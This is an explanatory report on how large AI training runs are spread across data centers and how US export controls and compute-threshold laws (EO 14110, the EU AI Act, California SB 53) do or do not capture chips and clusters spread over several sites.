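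## One company's training run spread over distant data centers

Groups that train over the public internet lack chips, whereas the largest AI companies can buy them but struggle to find enough electricity to run them in one place. Some of these companies have therefore trained a single model across several data centers, and others have built private networks to do so. Because one company controls every site and can pay for fast links, it can often use ordinary data parallelism, with the sites exchanging data at every update.

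### Power, permits and older chips

In Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov expected the largest training clusters to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the biggest American power plant can supply. They use "decentralized" to mean training across multiple sites run by one company. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five would take some work. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. If they supply several smaller sites in different regions, they can replace a lost customer more easily.

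Microsoft opened a large training site in Atlanta in October 2025, several states away from its first site of this type, in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company had to spread the work out because of the availability of land and power.

A company with several sites may also want to use the chips it already owns. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that joins the new sites to earlier generations of AI supercomputers. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let old and new chips train together efficiently. Chips from competing manufacturers can also train one model together. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that a mixed cluster training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters reached up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia cluster.

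Multi-site training has drawbacks too. Every long link can fail, and the company needs permits from many local authorities. If a new training method turns out to need constant communication, the company will be able to run it only within a single site. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to secure the biggest sites they can and to combine several only when they have no other option.

Meta has so far been able to rely on one very large site. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. The campus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million.

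### Gemini and GPT-4.5

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on its TPU chips in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). The engineers used model parallelism within each group of chips and data parallelism between the groups. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, each group had 4,096 chips and held one copy of the model. Google's network was fast enough for the groups to exchange gradients at every update. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with newer chips in groups of 8,960. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour.

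Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 trained in two to four nearby buildings, which would have drawn 20 to 200 megawatts in total. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes Google sites that are farther apart, with three around Omaha, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. SemiAnalysis expected Google to join the four into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

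OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, on several clusters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the compute the model needed "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions only that the model was trained on Microsoft's supercomputers. The clusters may not have been far apart. Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply describing large training jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid".

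### Networks built for distant sites

In 2025, NVIDIA measured how fast 3,072 GPUs in one data center could train a model with 340 billion parameters. It then divided about the same number of GPUs between two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, and training ran at more than 96 percent of the original speed. The software sent data between the sites and within each site at the same time, so exchanging data added less to the training time.

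Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fiber for the dedicated network that connects them. According to Lockwood, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. The gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters, at 16 bits per number, is 32 terabits, which would take less than a tenth of a second to send if the network's full capacity were available between two sites. Microsoft did not name a model that had trained on both sites when it described the network.

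Meta has announced even faster links, with a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions (*Building Prometheus*, 2026). That is 40 to 120 times Microsoft's figure (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Meta did not say how far apart the regions are, but Sunkad and Baldonado's *OCP Summit 2026* (2026) mentions separate backbone networks for longer distances, which suggests that the petabit links are fairly short. But Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta plans AI clusters that span regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

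Network suppliers now treat such connections as a separate market, which they call "scale-across". *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on it.

### The 10-gigawatt study

Epoch AI worked out what a much larger run would require. Sevilla and Troynikov chose 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of capacity that usually sits idle. They imagined a data center beside each plant and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber joining them. They assumed plain data parallelism between the sites, without DiLoCo's savings.

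1. **Compute.** Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of 72 GPUs, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30 percent of their top speed, these would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as the run for Grok 4, the largest up to then.
2. **Model.** This would be enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them in use for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.
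3. **Time per update.** Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they make training much less efficient. Extrapolating from published research, the study put this size at 1.1 billion tokens. The run would then need 1.8 million updates, at 4.8 seconds each.
4. **Bandwidth.** At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second would carry it in about 190 milliseconds.
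5. **Delay.** Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in fiber, so the whole ring adds 24 milliseconds. The equipment at each site adds only 28 microseconds.

Each exchange would therefore take about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of the time spent computing. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Distance adds little to the delay, since nearly all of the exchange time is spent sending the data.

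The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million would go to buying and burying the fiber and $120 million to switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of GPUs would cost more than $150 billion. The network would make up less than 0.2 percent of the total cost.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable between the United States and Europe. Six petabits looked extreme in 2025, but a few months later Meta announced links with three to eight times as much capacity, probably over shorter distances.

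The assumption about batch size is less certain, because nobody has trained a model this large. If the best batch were only 63 million tokens, as for DeepSeek-V3, each update would take about 0.27 seconds of computing, and adding a 0.22-second exchange to each would make the run about 80 percent longer. The company could buy more bandwidth fairly cheaply, but the 24-millisecond delay would still add about 9 percent to the run's length.

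The power supply is also uncertain. Epoch AI acknowledges that these plants are unlikely to have that much capacity available, and uses them to show that enough power exists if it is drawn from many places. Each site would draw more than 200 megawatts, so dividing the run among 23 sites would not avoid the slow approvals for large grid connections.

### Core Automation's run on two continents' worth of distance

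In November 2026 the company Core Automation reported training a model with roughly 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles apart. The sites used different chips, and the link between them carried only 25 gigabits per second. The model turned out slightly better than one trained in the standard way with the same amount of compute.

This link would have been far too slow for plain data parallelism. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of such a model is 512 gigabits, which takes about 20 seconds to send at 25 gigabits per second. The distance adds only about 0.07 seconds each way. If each update took a few seconds to compute, the chips would be idle most of the time. If the data centers exchanged data only once every 100 updates, as in some versions of DiLoCo, the 20 seconds would matter little.

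The slight gain in quality is plausible, but it probably has nothing to do with distance. Charles and colleagues saw a similar gain with two copies of a model, which came from DiLoCo's extra optimizer step. Because the penalty for splitting grows with the number of copies, a good result with two sites is weak evidence of how a run with 23 would perform.

The slow link may matter more to regulators than the quality of the model. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design needs about 120 pairs of fibers between neighboring sites, with each pair carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. Core Automation's link had one thirty-second of the capacity of one such channel. A company can rent that much capacity on existing cables without digging up a road to lay new ones.

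### Can governments still see the run?

A limit on the size of a single site would not prevent runs like these. If a law capped every data center at one gigawatt, all 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt study would comply, because the largest would draw about 780 megawatts. The cluster rule in a 2023 American executive order had the same weakness, since it covered only machines in a single data center.

A single site is also hard to define. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. By that standard, Meta's Ohio campus is one data center, while Google's sites around Omaha are several. A law that counted each building separately would treat the Ohio campus as several data centers too.

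But each part of a very large run is itself large. The smallest site in the 10-gigawatt study would have about 1,530 racks, with 110,000 GPUs. At the study's price of $3 million per rack, the racks alone would cost $4.6 billion.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued in early 2025 that the problem was still manageable, drawing on Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research how governments can regulate computing power. Only about a dozen companies owned data centers that could supply enough compute for a leading model, even if they combined several sites, and a government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already knew which customers rented large amounts of compute, and could share this information to catch a customer who split a run among several providers. Anyone trying to build in secret would need sites too large to hide,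 and the construction needed to connect them with fiber would be conspicuous.

The point about fiber is the most outdated. It still holds for a company that exchanges full gradients after every update, but Core Automation's run needed no fiber construction. More companies are also becoming able to link sites. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* describes how WhiteFiber, a small cloud company, joined two data centers 83 kilometers apart into one cluster. This weakens the argument only a little, because DriveNets sold WhiteFiber the network and joining two sites does not give a company enough chips for a leading model.

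The largest sites remain easy to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how researchers spot them in satellite images by their enormous cooling equipment, then use permits and hardware specifications to help estimate their capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes such images as one way to verify future international agreements.

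Smaller sites are harder to find. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Under the assumptions of the 10-gigawatt study, a 100-megawatt site could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as the Grok 4 run. A developer could divide that run among five sites of 20 megawatts each. Epoch AI saw little benefit in dividing the 10-gigawatt run in its study among more than 1,000 sites, "except perhaps for concealing them".

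Satellite images therefore work best for runs at the frontier, and a run of any fixed size becomes easier to hide as chips improve. Chip purchases are harder to disguise, because the racks for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $1.5 billion whether the owner put them in one building or in fifty. But purchase records identify the owner of the chips, who may rent them to someone else. 404 Media also quotes Epoch AI as saying that companies sometimes keep these rentals secret, so a government would still need the cloud providers' records to learn who was training what.

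Transformer expected reinforcement learning to make monitoring harder, because chips exchange data less often in this kind of training, which reduces the need for large sites and fast links. INTELLECT-2 soon showed that scattered machines could do most of the computation. But the largest developers have not had to scatter their machines. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's reinforcement learning for Muse Wonder also ran on the Ohio supercluster, where the system did useful work more than 90 percent of the time.

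## US controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the fastest AI chips out of China. The first rule limited the bandwidth of a chip's links as well as its speed, which restricted how well a buyer could combine chips. Nvidia designed products to stay under the link limit, and a year after the first rule officials replaced that limit with a test meant to catch buyers who combine many small chips. By late 2026 American rules also counted chips in groups, in some cases across several data centers.

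### Speed and links in the October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once:

1. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more.
2. Its links to chips other than memory could carry 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions together.

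The rule gives two examples of how a chip can reach the first limit of 4,800, which are 300 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (16 × 300) and 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers (8 × 600). AI chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is about the same either way. The bureau would presume denial for most license applications.

The second limit restricted aggregation. Tensor parallelism, in which chips exchange results at every layer of a model, suffers most from slow links. If each step takes 3 milliseconds of computing and 1 millisecond of exchanging data, with no overlap, the chips compute 75 percent of the time. Links that carry only four-ninths as much data per second lengthen the exchange to 2.25 milliseconds and reduce that share to 57 percent. The buyer can still purchase as many chips as before, but each one does less computing in the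 same time.

A chip needed a license only if it was both fast and well connected, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by reducing either the chip's speed or its connectivity. Manufacturers did not have this choice under the MTOPS limits of the 1990s.

The 2022 rule also required exporters to get a license for many items intended for a "supercomputer" in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of 400 large equipment racks. A system of the same power in a larger space did not meet the definition, although modern networks can join machines in separate buildings.

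### The A800 and H800

Nvidia made versions of its two leading AI chips with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. It sold them in China as the A800 and the H800.

| Chip | Trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits | Score | Links between GPUs, gigabytes/s | License needed for China in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
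| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The H800 was legal to export even though it scored more than three times the speed limit. Nvidia did reduce its speed on 64-bit calculations, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

The cut also slowed only the links inside a server, which usually holds eight GPUs. In a cluster of thousands of these chips, data moves between servers through separate network cards, at the usual speed of about 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU. DeepSeek's H800 cluster had the same bandwidth between servers as the H100 cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.

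### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to the model's technical report, the main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days, and all stages together took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the full training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its experts were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token had to travel to eight of 256 experts in every such layer, wherever they were. Without countermeasures, exchanging data would have taken about as long as computing, and the GPUs would have been idle half of the time. DeepSeek's engineers made several changes:

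- They avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fast links most, and split the model into 16 pipeline stages instead.
- They allowed each token to visit experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server, and the links inside the server carried it to the right GPUs.
- They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU to manage these transfers, which used up 15 percent of the chip.
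- They fed data into the pipeline from both ends, so that a GPU could compute on one portion while it exchanged data for another.
- They did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, and sent tokens to the experts in that form, which halved the traffic compared with 16 bits.

DeepSeek's run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 340 trillion useful operations per second for each H800, compared with about 400 trillion for each of Meta's H100s. The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek because it used 8-bit arithmetic, at which both chips have twice the top speed they have at the 16 bits Meta used. Even so, cutting the speed of the links between chips by more than half evidently did not reduce the useful speed by close to half.

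The link limit made DeepSeek spend engineering time on a workaround and use 15 percent of each chip to manage traffic. But engineers have to solve such a problem only once, and DeepSeek published its solution.

DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence about export controls as a whole. It was trained on H800s, which were legal when they went on sale, so it shows what a Chinese company could do with chips that the United States had allowed. The training run was also fairly small. It used about an eleventh of the compute used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model and less than a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

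### Performance density, the 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 in China. The new limits omit the earlier test of how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, although the bureau says in one reply in the introduction that it kept the test. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test.

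The new rule kept the 4,800 limit on speed, now under the name total processing performance (TPP). It added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimeters

The density calculation counts only the chip area made with advanced transistors. A data center chip fell into the stricter of two categories if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. According to Export Compliance Daily, the second category covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

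A legal summary on Mondaq quotes US officials' concern that a buyer could get around the limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". A limit on chip speed alone leaves this option open, because a manufacturer could split one fast chip into two slower ones and sell both.

The A800's score of 4,992 exceeded the speed limit in 2022, but the chip needed no license because its links were below 600 gigabytes per second. In 2023 that score alone was enough to require one. The chip's density, which is its score divided by its area of 826 square millimeters, is 6.04, also above the density limit.

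If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold. But its area would be 413 square millimeters, so its density would still be 6.04, and it would need a license. A quarter of the design would have a TPP of 1,248, and neither category applies below 1,600. About 13 such quarters would match the TPP of one H100. The density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the license requirement by dividing a chip into a few pieces, but below a TPP of 1,600 only the cost of joining many small chips limits the buyer.

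A manufacturer could also make a chip slow for its size. Nvidia did this with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Because the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. Nearly seven H20s are needed to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, but H20s exchange data with each other faster than H800s do. The H20 also reads its memory faster than the H100, which helps when a trained model generates text.

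The density test did not apply to chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centers, such as gaming chips. These only had to stay under the TPP limit of 4,800. Nvidia made a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Three or four of them have the arithmetic speed of an H100. But each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and lacks the special links of a data-center GPU, so they would be poorly suited to training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which needs about 8 terabytes of memory for a single copy during ordinary training.

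The older formula for whole computers, Adjusted Peak Performance, remained in force alongside the new one. When a commenter said the two were inconsistent, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the AI limits apply to a single chip, while the older formula adds up the performance of several. The main US control on AI chips in 2023 therefore still applied to individual devices, although it was written with clusters in mind.

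### Huawei's large systems

Huawei clusters many weaker chips, the approach the density test was meant to prevent, using chips it designs itself. American rules bar it from using the most advanced foreign factories, and the 2022 rule restricts the equipment Chinese factories can buy. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones and that it made up for this partly by clustering them.

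Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips by optical fiber, so they can exchange data almost as if they were in one server. Nvidia's equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables. SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per chip, 16 bits | 780 | 2,500 |
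| Quadrillion FLOP/s in total | 300 | 180 |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack and has more than three times the memory, though each of its chips is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's. It uses five times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. It also needs 6,912 optical modules, which are expensive and can fail. The *Financial Times* reported a price of about $8 million, compared with $3 million for Nvidia's rack, so each unit of speed costs about 60 percent more.

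In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a much larger successor due at the end of 2026. Huawei compared it with Nvidia's planned rack for the same year, then called Vera Rubin NVL144.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Vera Rubin NVL144 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 72, each made of two dies |
| Quintillion FLOP/s in total, 8 bits | 8 | 1.2 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per chip, 8 bits | about 1,000 | about 16,700 |
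| Size | 160 cabinets, about 1,000 square meters | 1 rack |

Huawei's total is 6.7 times Nvidia's, but an Nvidia customer can match that by buying seven racks. The row for single chips is more informative. One Nvidia chip is about 17 times as fast as one Huawei chip, up from about 3 times in the earlier pair. Part of the increase comes from the change to 8-bit arithmetic, in which the 910C had no special advantage, but Huawei was clearly adding chips faster than it was improving them. These figures are top speeds announced before the machines were on sale.

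Such systems can train large models. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The training used 30 percent of the chips' peak computing speed, compared with about 40 percent for Meta's H100s. Huawei had a strong incentive to make its own chips work, and other developers have found it harder. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training, while using Huawei's to generate answers.

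### Total supply

Supporters of the controls argue that limiting the speed of each chip is useful even if Huawei can build a system faster than Nvidia's rack. Such a system needs more chips because each one is slower, and China can make only a limited number.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 160,000 H100s, or 1 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Kessler was defending his own agency's policy, and other estimates were higher. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, around twice as many as in 2025.

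Memory may limit China's production of AI chips more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China's main producer, CXMT, would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of these chips. Huawei could make more only while its stockpile of foreign memory lasted.

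In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favors keeping the controls, estimated that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On these figures, Huawei's output grows, but Nvidia's grows faster.

A calculation shows what such totals mean for a single training run. The run for Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

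1. To finish in 100 days, a cluster would have to perform 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second.
2. At 30 percent of its top speed, a 910C performs 2.3 × 10¹⁴, so the run would need about 247,000 of them, or 640 CloudMatrix systems.
3. These would draw about 360 megawatts. Nvidia's GB200 racks, with chips working at the same percentage, would need 77,000 GPUs and 155 megawatts.

A run of this size would therefore take more than Huawei's entire 2025 output, by Kessler's estimate, but less than half of what Huawei planned to make in 2026. A Chinese developer with enough political support could probably collect the chips for one such run, but only by taking them from everyone else who wanted to train models, run experiments or serve customers. American companies would meanwhile have moved on to larger runs.

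Power seems to be the weakest constraint. The extra 200 megawatts would be a serious obstacle in the United States, where large grid connections take years, but China has been adding generating capacity much faster. SemiAnalysis did not consider electricity a limit on Huawei's approach. Cost matters more, although a government that considers AI a strategic priority may be willing to pay.

Clustering makes up for weak chips in any one project, but the controls still limit how many projects China can run. They do this mainly through limits on chipmaking equipment, memory and foreign factories, which reduce the number of chips Huawei can make. The device rule contributes by keeping out imports that would fill the gap. These effects are not permanent. A commenter on the 2022 rule predicted that China would develop and make advanced chips itself, though more slowly and at significant cost. The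 Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers, and said it would adjust them as needed.

The supply argument also assumes that Chinese companies cannot obtain large numbers of American chips in other ways. They have had at least two: buying chips that the United States decided to allow and renting chips in other countries.

### Sales that the United States has allowed

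In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export its H20 chip to China. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls much further in January. Officials now decide case by case, without a presumption of denial, on exports from the United States to buyers in China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, almost seven times that of an H20, and has more and faster memory than the H100.

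The chips may be exported only if an independent American laboratory tests them, the sales do not delay orders from American customers, and the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China must also not exceed 50 percent of what the manufacturer has shipped for use in the United States.

That last condition limits the number of chips, which none of the earlier speed tests did, but the limit is loose. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, which would have more total computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. At the speed of Meta's H100s, they could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, over three times the Grok 4 run. Officials can refuse a license well before sales reach that level. But if total supply is what holds China back, this rule matters more than any change in the definition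 of a controlled chip.

An earlier plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have capped totals more broadly. It set up a worldwide licensing system under which most countries could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over about three years, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

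### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until that month, a Chinese company could legally use chips over a network even if it was barred from buying them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the bureau held that export rules do not cover computing power supplied over a network, a view the bureau repeated in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

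Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its offices abroad. Some exporters wondered whether this requirement still applied after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had moved it to another part of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it still applied.

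The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to rented chips on November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

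The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely to let chips pass on to others. Shipments to American companies in those countries are exempt if the sender reports the transactions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, through which some chips may have reached China.

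Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, either at one data center or across "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The rule is the first of the AI chip controls to add up machines at different sites.

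The threshold of 12 million is the combined score of about 758 H100s, or a little over four GB200 racks. At the speed of Meta's H100s, 758 of them would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 required. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would score 32 million, so the threshold is low enough to cover a run like DeepSeek's at a single site.

How the controls apply is less clear when the customer links the sites. Suppose that a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each site is below the threshold but has enough memory for several copies of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. The company could use a method such as DiLoCo to train one model across all ten sites. In 100 days, the 7,000 GPUs could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, before accounting for any loss from splitting the training.

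Whether those ten sites are "linked" depends on how officials read the definition. The owners share no network and may not know of each other, but the sites would share work through the customer's software. The license requirement also depends on what the exporter or data center knows, and a customer who wanted to stay below the threshold would have no reason to tell them about the other sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment by January 19, 2027, on how the rule adds up sites.

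## Laws that count the training run or the cluster

In 2023, a United States executive order introduced one rule based on a model's total training compute and another for computing clusters. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws with their own training-compute thresholds. None of these rules forbids large training runs. Depending on the rule, a developer who passes the threshold has to report to officials, assess the model's risks or publish safety plans.

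### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports covered the company's training plans, who owned the model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests.

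Anyone who owned a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (gigabits per second).
- Its theoretical top speed for training AI was 10²⁰ operations per second.

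At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters are slower. Meta's H100s ran at about 40 percent of their top speed when they trained Llama 3, and at that rate the same work would take 29 days.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. The definition did not specify which to use. But a developer that trained for 100 days could pass 10²⁶ operations with roughly 29,000 H100s, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

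### The words "single datacenter"

The word "transitively" broadened the definition. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link. The bandwidth condition was also easy to meet, since each GPU in Meta's Llama 3 cluster had four times the required 100 gigabits per second.

The words "single datacenter" meant that officials could not count machines at separate sites together. Suppose a company had 60,000 H100s at each of two sites. Together they would exceed 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, but neither site would alone, so the definition would not cover them even if the link between the sites carried thousands of times more than 100 gigabits per second. A link like Core Automation's, at 25 gigabits per second, would also have failed the bandwidth condition. Under the run rule, however, the company would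 have had to report any model it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if it used both sites.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Under the provisional definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met all three conditions. This left the same gap as the cluster rule, because a run spread over several smaller data centers would not have counted, however many operations it used.

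This was easy to fix in drafting. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, used the same figures for bandwidth and speed but, as Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, did not require a single data center. The governor vetoed the bill that September. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips, which counts "linked data centers" together, now covers some of the same activity for customers headquartered in China.

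### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. This covers the "cumulative" computation used in training, which under the Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must meet extra requirements. As Harned explains, the European Commission can also put a model in this category on other grounds, such as benchmark results, and can amend the threshold as the technology improves.

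California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Reinforcement learning is the stage that developers can most easily spread over scattered machines, so a law that left it out would have missed a growing share of the work.

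SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

Neither law's threshold depends on where the machines are or how they are connected.

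| Rule | Threshold | Machines at separate sites | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations | Included | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Excluded | Revoked in January 2025 |
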